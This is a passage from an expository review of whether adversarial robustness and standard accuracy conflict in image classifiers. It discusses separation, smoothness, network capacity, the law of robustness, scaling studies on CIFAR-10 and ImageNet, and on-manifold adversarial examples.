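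The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few images. In SVHN, one image appears twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and another close pair includes a clearly mislabelled image. Restricted ImageNet has three images that each appear twice, labelled "cat" in one copy and "dog" in the other, and two very noisy images. No classifier can match both labels of a duplicated image, with or without an attacker, but a few cases among tens of thousands of images can't explain a gap of several points.

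An L-infinity distance of 0.212 means only that at least one of the 3,072 brightness values in a CIFAR-10 image differs by 54 steps out of 255. Two very similar photographs can differ that much in a single value. This doesn't affect the existence proof, since an attacker limited to 8 steps can't close a gap of 54 in even one value. But it matters a great deal for learning, because such distances are a poor guide to what an image shows.

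### Why a finite sample can't settle the matter

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem requires separation across the whole distribution, not just among the images they measured. They argue that images of different classes must rarely, if ever, come close together, since no such pair appears in the test sets. This is reasonable for closeness to the training images. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and if more than about 0.03% of new images lay within 0.062 of a differently labelled training image, the test set would probably contain one. But the 50,000 training images are a tiny part of what the distribution can produce, and the test doesn't show how close new images come to the rest.

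The artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues shows how misleading such a measurement can be. Suppose we drew 50,000 inputs from it, using the same numbers as before. In each weak feature, two inputs of opposite classes would differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and across 10,000 features at least one difference would almost certainly be large. The closest of the roughly 600 million pairs with opposite labels would typically be about 4.4 apart in L-infinity distance, more than 30 times the 0.12 needed at a budget of 0.06.

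The sample would therefore pass the separation test easily, and some classifier would have perfect robust accuracy on all 50,000 inputs. But on the distribution, no classifier can exceed 95% robust accuracy, and one with 99% standard accuracy can't exceed 19% robust accuracy. Wide separation in a finite sample makes near-duplicates an unlikely cause of the accuracy gap, but it doesn't rule out the kind of conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe, in which many weak features add up.

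Yang and colleagues also cite evidence from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, but this evidence has the same limitation. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, and separately Pydi and Jog, used optimal transport to estimate the lowest robust error any classifier could have on standard datasets. The idea is to pair inputs of different classes that lie within 2ε of each other. Under attack, every classifier must fail on at least one member of each pair, so more pairs mean a higher unavoidable error. According to Yang and colleagues, the bound was zero at typical budgets. The bound has to be zero on any finite sample with no close pairs, so it adds little to the distance measurements. It would also be zero for a sample from the artificial distribution, even though the true minimum error there is 5%.

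Proving that an accurate and robust classifier exists also doesn't show that it can be learned from training data. The distance-based classifier needs to know every possible image of every class. Given only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. Separation guarantees that a new photograph of a cat is some distance from every training image of a dog, but the closest training image may still be of a dog.

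Yang and colleagues included the test images in training to show that ordinary networks can at least represent a robust and accurate classifier. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-40-10 reached 100.00% standard accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031, apparently under ten-step PGD. The figures were 100.00% and 99.90% on SVHN, and 99.99% and 99.98% on MNIST at a budget of 0.1. Networks of this size can therefore fit these particular images robustly, but because they were trained on the test images, their test accuracy measures memorisation. A large enough network could presumably fit a sample from the artificial distribution just as robustly, even though no classifier is both robust and highly accurate on the distribution as a whole.

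### Smooth networks that overfit

Yang and colleagues considered two possible reasons why training doesn't find a robust and accurate classifier for photographs, if one exists. Networks might change their outputs too abruptly near the data, or they might fail to generalize from training images to new ones.

The first explanation relies on the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the correct class leads by a wide margin and the scores change slowly around an image, no small alteration can change the label. In the distance-based classifier, dividing each distance by r gives scores with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. Yang and colleagues estimated a local version for trained networks. For each test image, they searched within the budget for the alteration that changed the outputs most relative to its size, then averaged the ratios,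 with lower values indicating a smoother network.

The table gives their results for a WideResNet-40-10 on CIFAR-10, using a ten-step PGD attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.031. Gradient regularisation penalises steep changes in the loss, and local linearity regularisation penalises curvature in it. The version of robust self-training used here adds the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss.

| Training method | Local Lipschitz constant | Standard accuracy, training images | Standard accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
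|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 425.71 | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.53 | 94.90% | 80.74% | 25.26% | 21.32% |
| Local linearity regularisation | 94.68 | 100.00% | 91.44% | 26.55% | 22.05% |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| Robust self-training (λ = 2) | 23.80 | 99.73% | 83.87% | 85.29% | 41.75% |
| TRADES (β = 6) | 13.05 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |

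Yang and colleagues conclude that smoother networks are mostly more robust, and the extremes of the table support this. But smoothness alone isn't enough, because gradient regularisation produced a network almost as smooth as the adversarially trained one, with half the robust accuracy and lower standard accuracy. With TRADES, raising β from 3 to 6 cut the Lipschitz constant from 22.42 to 13.05 and raised robust accuracy by about 2 points, but lowered standard accuracy by about 1.

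The adversarially trained network labels 99.84% of unaltered training images correctly, almost as many as the ordinary network, but on unaltered test images it is 10.3 percentage points behind. Nearly all the loss in standard accuracy therefore appears only on new images. Robust accuracy drops even more, from 93.45% on training images to 43.51% on test images. In this experiment, the network was large enough to fit the training set with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images, but what it learned generalised poorly.

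The loss of standard accuracy was smaller on the easier tasks. On Restricted ImageNet, with a budget of only 0.005, adversarial training reached 90.33% standard accuracy, compared with 93.47% for standard training. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the larger of two networks reached 99.59% with TRADES and 99.51% with standard training, so robust training caused no measurable loss of accuracy.

Yang and colleagues then tried dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. On SVHN it helped every robust method. With TRADES at β = 3, standard accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%, while the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images shrank from 33.3 points to 7.9. The training set and network were otherwise the same, so some of the earlier loss on SVHN came from the training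 procedure, not from a conflict in the distribution.

On CIFAR-10 the improvement from dropout was smaller and less consistent. For TRADES at β = 6, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and barely changed standard accuracy. For adversarial training and robust self-training, dropout raised standard accuracy by about 1.6 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy and made the networks less smooth. That doesn't fit Yang and colleagues' summary that dropout improves smoothness for all methods. They ran each experiment once, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. The highest standard accuracy for a robust network with dropout was 86.43%, still 7.4 points below the ordinary network.

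These networks were not the best of their time, nor were they meant to be. Yang and colleagues used no weight decay, a standard safeguard against overfitting, which may have made the generalisation gaps larger than necessary. Their conclusion that the trade-off results from current methods also goes further than the experiment supports, because overfitting can come from a poor training procedure or from too few images, and dropout can reduce it in either case. The results make limited capacity an unlikely explanation for this network on CIFAR-10, but they don't show whether the cause is a flaw in the methods or a shortage of data.

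### How far robustness moves the ideal boundary

Many natural distributions don't satisfy separation because their classes meet or overlap. Morris and colleagues study two classes that meet at a boundary, and ask how far the most robust classifier's boundary can lie from the Bayes-optimal one. They allow any classifier, and represent each as the region of input space that it assigns to class 1. A₀ is the Bayes-optimal region, and A(ε) is the region with the lowest worst-case error.

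Their measure of geometric accuracy is the Hausdorff distance between the two regions. Roughly, one takes the point in either region that lies farthest from the other region, and measures how far away it is. They restrict the measurement to a bounded part of the input space. As the budget ε shrinks, they prove that

- the distance is at most of order ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth
- the distance is at most of order √ε if the boundary may have corners

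Corners matter because minimising worst-case error favours a shorter boundary. An attacker can push any input within ε of the boundary across it, and the number of such inputs is roughly proportional to ε times the boundary's length (or its area, in higher dimensions). Cutting off the tip of a corner to a depth r reduces the error from attacks by an amount of order εr. It also mislabels the inputs in the tip, which adds error of order r³, because the tip's area is of order r² and the advantage of one class over the other there is of order r. The two effects balance when r is of order √ε. Morris and colleagues use similar calculations to argue that neither rate can generally be improved.

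Robustness therefore moves the ideal boundary in these distributions, but only slightly when the budget ε is small. The new rates don't depend on the number of input dimensions, d, whereas an earlier result by Morris and Murray bounded the distance by a multiple of ε^(1/(d + 2)). For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and a budget of 0.031, that factor is about 0.999, so the earlier bound was practically useless.

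For a smooth boundary, the constant in the bound is typically proportional to the input dimension d. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions and the usual perturbation budget is 0.031, so the product is about 95. Two images with brightness between 0 and 1 can be at most 1 apart in L-infinity distance, so unless the rest of the constant is very small, the bound does not limit a classifier for CIFAR-10 at this budget.

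Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, but the number of images needed grows exponentially with dimension. Even for the weaker √ε bound, and ignoring constants, a budget of 0.031 would require roughly 10 to the power 6,950 images of CIFAR-10's size. Their assumptions are also very different from those of Yang and colleagues. Morris and colleagues assume that inputs from at least one class can occur everywhere in the region studied, which rules out both an empty gap between classes and images confined to a thin surface in pixel space.

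The result doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because the two consider different budgets. Morris and colleagues show what happens on a fixed distribution as the budget ε becomes small, whereas the conflict in the artificial distribution occurs at a budget large enough to reverse all its weak features. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as one about linear classifiers and contrast it with their own, which allows classifiers of any complexity. Allowing more complex classifiers therefore doesn't remove the conflict.

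Geometric accuracy also differs from test accuracy, which depends on how many inputs lie between the two boundaries and how strongly they favour one class. Close to the Bayes-optimal boundary, both classes are almost equally likely, so mislabelling an input there adds little to the expected error. Under the conditions of Morris and colleagues, moving the boundary by a small distance D should add an error of order D² at most, or ε² for smooth boundaries and ε for boundaries with corners. In high dimensions, however, a thin layer around the boundary can contain most of the data. In the artificial distribution, a typical input lies about 0.03 in L-infinity from the point where the average of its weak features changes sign. Moving that boundary by 0.06, the attacker's budget, could change the label assigned to nearly every input in one of the classes.

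## Whether robustness and accuracy compete for network capacity

Even if a classifier can be both robust and accurate on photographs, it may be too complex for the networks that people train. A small network would then use part of its capacity to resist attacks, leaving less for labelling unaltered images.

### Why a robust boundary is more complex

Standard training requires a network to classify each training image correctly. Adversarial training requires it to also classify correctly every version of the image within the perturbation budget. For an L-infinity budget, these versions form a cube around the image, with 3,072 dimensions on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-dimensional drawing in which a straight line separates two groups of points but cuts through some of the squares drawn around them. A boundary that avoids every square has to bend around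 their corners, and a network needs more capacity to represent the bends.

A network too small to keep its decision boundary outside the region of allowed perturbations around every image can gain robust accuracy by giving up standard accuracy. Suppose it labels an image correctly, but an attack can change the label. If training simply counted errors under attack, that image would already count as an error, just like an image mislabelled without an attack. Moving the boundary past the image wouldn't add to the count, and would reduce it if the move also took the boundary out of the regions around two other correctly labelled images. Robust accuracy would rise and standard accuracy would fall. In practice, training uses the cross-entropy loss, which weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because the worst-case loss keeps growing as the boundary moves further past the image.

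The argument leads to three predictions about networks trained on the same data with the same method:

- The smallest networks have the largest accuracy gap.
- The gap shrinks as networks grow, and closes once they are large enough.
- Extra size improves adversarially trained networks more than ordinary ones.

Confirming all three would not quite prove the argument. Larger networks are often easier to optimise, and they generalise differently to new images, so they could do better for reasons other than being able to represent a complex boundary. A small network that can fit the unaltered training images but not the attacked ones would be more direct evidence.

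### A conflict for linear classifiers only

Nakkiran proves that limited capacity can cause a trade-off even when the data distribution doesn't. In his simplest example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of n numbers. Each number independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The "simple" classifiers are the linear ones, which multiply each number by a weight, add the results and output the sign of the total.

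A linear classifier that weights every number equally takes a majority vote. When n is 40,000, the total averages 800 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 200, so the vote is right about 99.997% of the time.

If an attacker can change every number by up to 0.5, the total can move by 20,000, from 800 on the correct side to 19,200 on the wrong side. Robust accuracy is then practically zero. Other weights don't solve the problem, because the attack can always shift the total by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, while the evidence for the correct label averages at most 0.02 times that sum.

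A linear classifier can still gain some robustness by using fewer numbers. If it uses only one, the attacker can reduce a +1 to 0.5 but can't change its sign, so standard and robust accuracy are both 51%. With 101 equally weighted numbers, standard accuracy rises to about 58% and robust accuracy falls to about one in a million. Nakkiran proves a general version for linear classifiers that give equal weight to every number they use:

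robust accuracy ≤ (standard error rate)^γ

The constant γ depends on the budget but not on n. As the standard error rate approaches zero, robust accuracy must also approach zero.

A slightly more complex classifier avoids the trade-off. It rounds every number to +1 or −1 and then takes the majority vote. A +1 that the attacker has reduced to 0.5 rounds back to +1, so the attack has no effect. Standard and robust accuracy are both 99.997%. In the artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the trade-off holds for every classifier.

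Rounding is a small addition, but Nakkiran's second example shows that robustness can require much more capacity. The input contains a string of random bits and one extra number that gives the label directly but is small enough for an attacker to erase. The label is also a function of the bits, chosen so that computing it takes time exponential in the number of bits. A standard classifier can use the extra number, but a robust one has to compute the function. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests using instead a function that is too hard for neural networks of a given size.

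These examples prove that robustness and accuracy can compete for capacity. They don't show how much capacity a network needs to classify photographs, and deep networks can represent far more complex functions than linear classifiers can.

### A law relating smoothness to size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a result that covers deep networks and gives an actual number of parameters. It gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which is low for smooth functions and high for ones that change abruptly:

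Lipschitz constant ≥ C · √(n · d / p)

Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of values in each input and p the number of parameters. C depends on how closely the function fits the training labels, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. There are three assumptions:

- The function varies smoothly with its parameters, none of which is enormous.
- The inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. High-dimensional normal distributions satisfy it, as do points spread evenly over a sphere.
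- The labels contain random noise, and the function's average squared error on the training data is lower than the variance of that noise.

The proof first considers a single function with Lipschitz constant L and training labels that are +1 or −1 at random. By isoperimetry, the function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is unlikely to match both kinds of label. The probability that it fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class of functions with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For any of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the data, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

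CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. With C = 1, a function that fits the noisy labels with a Lipschitz constant of 1 needs at least 154 million parameters, whereas about 50,000 are enough to fit the labels without any smoothness requirement. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which would be 5.1 for a network with 6 million parameters and 1.7 for one with 53 million.

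For suitable distributions, the parameter count is also about as low as it can be. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that stores every training image and adds a smooth bump at each one, which takes n(d + 1) parameters. The function fits its training data robustly but has learned nothing about new images. Bubeck and Sellke also show that training a large network and compressing it into a small one doesn't get around the law, except by a logarithmic factor.

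### How many dimensions a photograph has

The count of 154 million parameters treats all 3,072 pixel values as independent dimensions. Photographs occupy only a tiny part of pixel space, so the relevant d may be much smaller. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with an "effective dimension" in place of d, and prove this for some curved surfaces. They cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 is between these, the law would require only 0.5 to 2 million parameters, fewer than most networks in robustness research have. But a low estimate of dimension doesn't by itself give a low count, because the law also depends on the size of the surface. Under the law, a sphere with a tenth of the usual radius is equivalent to one with 100 times as many dimensions.

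Bubeck and Sellke test their law against the experiments of Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, where robust accuracy jumps from roughly 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reaches about 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. The ranges overlap only because the effective dimension is adjustable; using all 784 pixels would give 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

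For ImageNet, the conclusion depends on the effective dimension chosen for the images. "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" counts 14 million images and supposes that their effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 values in each image. Its law then requires 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust ImageNet networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The paper suggests that good robust models may not exist yet simply because networks are too small. However, it also cites an estimate of 40 dimensions, which lowers the requirement to about 560 million parameters, and some of those networks already had that many. The count of 14 million images is also about ten times the size of the 1,000-class training set that most robust networks learn from.

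*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops the assumption about the distribution and requires only that inputs have bounded size. The dimension then disappears from the bound, which becomes proportional to √(n/p). For CIFAR-10, it would require only about 50,000 parameters for a Lipschitz constant of 1. This is a lower bound, so 50,000 may not be enough. The larger count still holds for any distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, so whether it applies to CIFAR-10 depends on whether photographs do. Wu, Huang and Zhang point out that networks with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, which is more consistent with their count than with one based on all the pixels.

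They also prove a second bound, proportional to n^(1/d), that holds for networks of any size. It matters only when the number of images, n, is exponentially large compared with the dimension, d. It is hardly an obstacle for CIFAR-10, where n^(1/d) is 1.004 with all 3,072 dimensions and about 1.3 with 40.

### Fitting noise and labelling new images

Even if the effective dimension were known, the law wouldn't imply that small robust networks must lose standard accuracy. It applies only to functions whose training error is below the noise level. A network that learned the true pattern and ignored the noise could have the highest possible standard accuracy, and the law wouldn't limit how small or smooth it could be. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level might avoid the need for a large network.

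Image datasets contain appreciable noise. Wu, Huang and Zhang cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in widely used datasets is mislabelled or otherwise inaccurate. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively interpret noise more broadly, as the hard part of the task that reasonably good ordinary networks still get wrong on new images. Under that interpretation, the law would apply to standard accuracy, because a small, smooth network couldn't learn the hard part. But the theorem is about random label noise, and hard photographs usually have correct labels.

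The law also uses different measures from the experiments. It bounds the steepest change in the network's output anywhere, whereas robust accuracy depends on changes near actual images. It uses L2 distance and squared error, while most experiments use L-infinity budgets and classification. Most importantly, it describes the fit to training data, while robust accuracy is measured on new images. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between the two a "fantastic open problem".

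More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up that problem. They start from the fact that on new data no function can have an average squared error below the noise variance σ². A function that does better than this on its training data must therefore do worse on new data. If the function is also smooth, an attack adds little to its training error, so the difference between training and new data remains under attack:

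robust error on new data − robust error on training data ≥ σ² − (√s + Lρ)²

Here s is the average squared error on the unaltered training data, L is the Lipschitz constant and ρ is the L2 budget. For example, if σ² = 0.04, s = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.05, robust error is at least 0.0175 higher on new data than on the training data. So a smooth function can fit its training data robustly and still overfit.

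More and colleagues then ask how smooth such a function can be. They recover the n^(1/d) bound of Wu, Huang and Zhang when they consider all functions of a given smoothness, and a bound that also depends on the perturbation budget when they consider only functions with small robust loss. Neither bound directly includes the number of parameters, which they say would enter only with an extra assumption such as isoperimetry. So their theory connects smoothness to robustness on new images, but gives no reason to expect larger networks to generalise better under attack.

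### When very small networks fail

The clearest experimental support for the capacity argument comes from very small networks. Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had two convolutional layers, of 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubled its width. They trained each version with and without PGD attacks, which had an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Even the small networks became accurate with standard training, but the smallest ones gave every image the same label after PGD training.

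As width increased, the networks learned to classify attacked images, and the loss on the attacked training images fell. This supports the capacity argument because training loss measures fit rather than generalisation. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide, and the wider one again had lower training loss under attack. But even the wide network had lower standard accuracy after adversarial training (87.3%) than after standard training (95.2%). The adversarially trained wide network had a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

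Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, offer another possible explanation for the collapse of small networks. Adversarial training is harder to optimise because a tiny change in the parameters can switch the worst-case image to a different one, abruptly changing the gradient. They prove that the possible size of these jumps grows with the perturbation budget. In their experiments, larger budgets made it harder for deep networks to leave the poor region where training starts, and some networks gave every image the same label.

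For linear classifiers, Liu and colleagues prove that such a constant output is the best solution once the budget is large enough. An attack reduces the correct label's lead in proportion to the size of the weights, so beyond some budget any non-zero weights do worse than zero weights. In that case the collapse comes from the limits of the classifier. The theorem doesn't extend to deep networks, which start training with weights close to zero and may get stuck there. Liu and colleagues achieved better robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial training by starting with a small budget and varying it in cycles. Retraining the smallest MNIST networks this way would help show whether they lacked the capacity for a robust solution or training failed to find it.

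The prediction that small networks lose the most accuracy therefore holds for very small networks, though the reason is uncertain. These networks are much smaller than the robust CIFAR-10 networks in current use, which often have tens or hundreds of millions of parameters.

### Width and weak attacks

Mądry and colleagues also reported that extra width made networks more robust to single-step attacks even without adversarial training. This may not mean that capacity alone helps, because single-step attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, corrected two such failures in ordinary networks. When a network was so confident that the gradient vanished, they aimed the attack at the second most likely class. They also replaced abrupt operations inside the network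 with smooth approximations when computing the gradient.

On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, a 28-layer WideResNet kept 21.9% accuracy under the plain single-step attack, and a small six-layer network kept 19.5%. After both corrections, the order reversed: the WideResNet kept 5.9% and the small network 8.7%. The order also reversed on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where a 50-layer WideResNet fell from 19.8% to 2.9% and a smaller network fell from 11.3% to 7.4%. But on SVHN, the larger network stayed well ahead after the corrections.

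The reversals in these comparisons show that a weak attack can create an apparent benefit. Under PGD, the CIFAR-10 WideResNet had practically no robust accuracy even before the corrections. The reversals don't measure the effect of width alone, because the networks also differ in design. The results also come from ordinary networks, so they don't establish whether size helps adversarially trained ones.

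### Deeper networks on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested this by varying network depth. They gave residual networks of 152 to 638 layers the same adversarial training on ImageNet, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, four times the usual one. They measured robust accuracy with 2,000 steps of targeted PGD, which pushes each image toward one randomly chosen wrong class. This is easier to resist than an attack that can aim at any wrong class, so their robust accuracies aren't comparable with AutoAttack results.

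| Layers | Standard accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Xie and Yuille found that going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy in adversarial training. In standard training, the same change added only 0.5 points of standard accuracy, from 78.9% to 79.4%. They conclude that adversarial training has a much greater need for depth, but this compares robust accuracy with standard accuracy. The trade-off depends on standard accuracy in both kinds of network. The adversarially trained networks gained 3.3 points of standard accuracy, so the gap shrank from 16.8 points to 14.0.

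Ordinary networks also had fewer errors left to remove, which could exaggerate the difference. But the extra layers also removed a larger share of the adversarially trained network's errors on unaltered images, 8.7% compared with 2.4% for the ordinary network. Size therefore helped adversarial training more on either measure here, as predicted.

At 638 layers, the deepest adversarially trained network was still about 12 points less accurate on standard images than an ordinarily trained one, assuming ordinary training stayed at about 79.4%. Xie and Yuille's finding that ordinary training levels off beyond 200 layers suggests that it did. They give the 638-layer network's gain in standard accuracy over the 152-layer network as 6.1 points in their text, but their detailed results show 5.1. Each doubling of depth added about 2.9 points of standard accuracy up to 338 layers and about 2 points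 after that.

These gains are probably too large to be chance effects of tuning. Changing only the batch size moved the 152-layer network's robust accuracy between 41.9% and 43.3%, much less than the 4.5 points gained from depth. It is less clear that the shallower networks lacked capacity. Xie and Yuille suspect underfitting, but they give results for test images, and the deeper networks might instead have been easier to train or have generalised better. Xie and Yuille also found that a single set of convolutional filters could serve both ordinary and attacked images when each kind had its own normalisation, so a shortage of filters can't explain the whole gap.

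In the later paper *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found nearly the opposite of the third prediction. Larger networks did not bring proportionate gains in robustness, and adversarial training differed from standard training in this respect. The disagreement may come partly from the range of network sizes. Beyond 200 layers, ordinary networks on ImageNet had almost stopped improving, so even modest gains from adversarial training looked large by comparison. Where ordinary networks are still improving quickly, their gains could easily be the larger ones.

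### Trading size for data on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied size and data together. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from generators of different quality. To the results they fitted curves such as

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

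where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and E the loss that would remain if both were infinite. A, B and the exponents are constants estimated from the experiments. Better synthetic images lower the remaining loss E.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that, with good synthetic images, extra computation is best used to enlarge the network and the training set at about the same rate. If capacity were the main shortage, it would be better to enlarge the network much faster than the training set. A network half the optimal size could reach the same loss with only about 10% more computation by training on more images.

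On CIFAR-10, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about one point more than the previous record holder, a WideResNet with 267 million parameters. The smaller network was trained with the same amount of computation but more data, and its standard accuracy was almost the same (93.11%, compared with 93.25%). More images can evidently compensate for a smaller network at this scale, so a shortage of parameters probably doesn't explain most of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10.

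The WideResNet that Yang and colleagues trained adversarially provides similar evidence. It classified most of its training images correctly even under attack, but was much less accurate on new ones. A larger network might still have generalised better, but not because it had more room to be both accurate and robust on the training images.

The results also show that the law of robustness hardly applies to this kind of training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images, for which nd is about 900 billion, almost 3,000 times the number of parameters in the largest network they used to fit their curves. Taken literally, the law would suggest that so many images make a smooth fit impossible, yet adding images improved robustness. The law's condition probably isn't met, because a network trained on most images only once or twice has little opportunity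 to memorise their noise.

Larger networks and more data continued to help. The best network is RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 entry from 2024, and in 2025 the long-trained vision transformers of Wu, Song and colleagues improved on both its standard and its robust accuracy. But the fitted curves predict that WideResNets would level off at about 90% robust accuracy even with unlimited perfect data, and that reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. They fitted the curves to a loss that combines errors on unaltered and attacked images, so the curves don't predict whether the gap in standard accuracy would close.

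Another option is to spend more computation on each answer instead of on a larger network. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), a study mostly of small models that process both images and text, found that this can improve results on unaltered inputs without improving them on attacked ones. The extra computation can greatly improve robustness if training has prepared the model to use it.

### Attacked images that people mislabel

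The predicted ceiling of 90% might reflect the limits of WideResNets and their training, or it might come from the test itself. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack defeated their best network and asked three members of their team, along with GPT-4, to label the altered versions. The people averaged about 64% accuracy. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

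An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 images failed this test. In 39% of them, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

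The estimate for people is rough. The three labellers knew the research, and they might have missed some of the images they were assumed to get right. Attacks designed to fool people, rather than the network, might have fooled them more often. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling could also be a coincidence, because the ceiling was extrapolated far beyond the networks used to fit the curve.

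Still, the invalid images are evidence that the usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 sometimes lets an attacker change what a picture shows. No classifier, however large, can match both human judgment and the original label on such an image. This limits robust accuracy directly. It may also reduce standard accuracy, because preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training create invalid images too. A network trained to label a picture "horse" when it now looks like a deer may label real deer less accurately, whatever its size.

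## Experiments that separate errors on and off the data manifold

Most attacked images look like the original with faint noise that no camera would record. They lie off the data manifold, the low-dimensional set of images that the data distribution can produce. Standard accuracy depends only on how a classifier labels images on the manifold. If attacks succeed only off the manifold and the classes lie far enough apart, a classifier could correct those errors without changing its standard accuracy.

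Stutz and colleagues built their experiments on this idea. They distinguish regular adversarial examples, which need only respect the perturbation budget and so can leave the manifold, from on-manifold adversarial examples, which stay on it and keep their true label. They make four claims:

- Regular adversarial examples leave the manifold.
- On-manifold adversarial examples exist.
- On-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, and training on them raises standard accuracy.
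- Robustness to regular attacks and standard accuracy do not necessarily conflict.

### A dataset with a known manifold

Checking whether an image lies on the manifold requires a description of every image the distribution can produce. Nobody has one for photographs, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele made FONTS, a dataset that comes with one. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. According to their *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019), a program draws each letter of each typeface 112 times, with a random shift, shear, size and rotation (up to 90 degrees either way). This gives 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels, 960,000 of them for training.

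Besides the letter and the typeface, six numbers determine each image: two for the shift, two for the shear, one for the size and one for the rotation. The program that turns them into an image serves as the decoder. It is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate, for example, how a slight rotation would change a network's loss.

For three other datasets, Stutz and colleagues had to learn an approximate manifold. EMNIST is a larger relative of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST has small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes, and CelebA has photographs of faces, which the networks labelled male or female. For each class, they trained a VAE-GAN, a generative model with three parts. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. A discriminator learns to tell decoded images from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards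 realistic output. Because each class has its own model, every image from the decoder for the digit 8 should be an 8. The approximation is imperfect, and on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA the decoded images differ visibly from real ones.

### The same attack in pixels and in latent codes

The two attacks maximise the same loss but change different things:

regular attack: max L(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ at most ε

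on-manifold attack: max L(θ, dec(z + ζ), y), with ‖ζ‖ at most η

Here z is the latent code of image x, and dec is the decoder. The regular attack adds a change δ to the pixels. The on-manifold attack adds a change ζ to the latent code and decodes the result. On FONTS, for example, it might tilt an E by a few degrees and shift it slightly to the left. Both attacks take up to 40 gradient steps.

The main experiments used an L-infinity budget of 0.3, which in pixel space lets each pixel change by up to 76 of 255 brightness steps. A latent budget has no fixed size in pixels, so readers can compare how each attack's success rate varies from network to network, but not the two rates directly.

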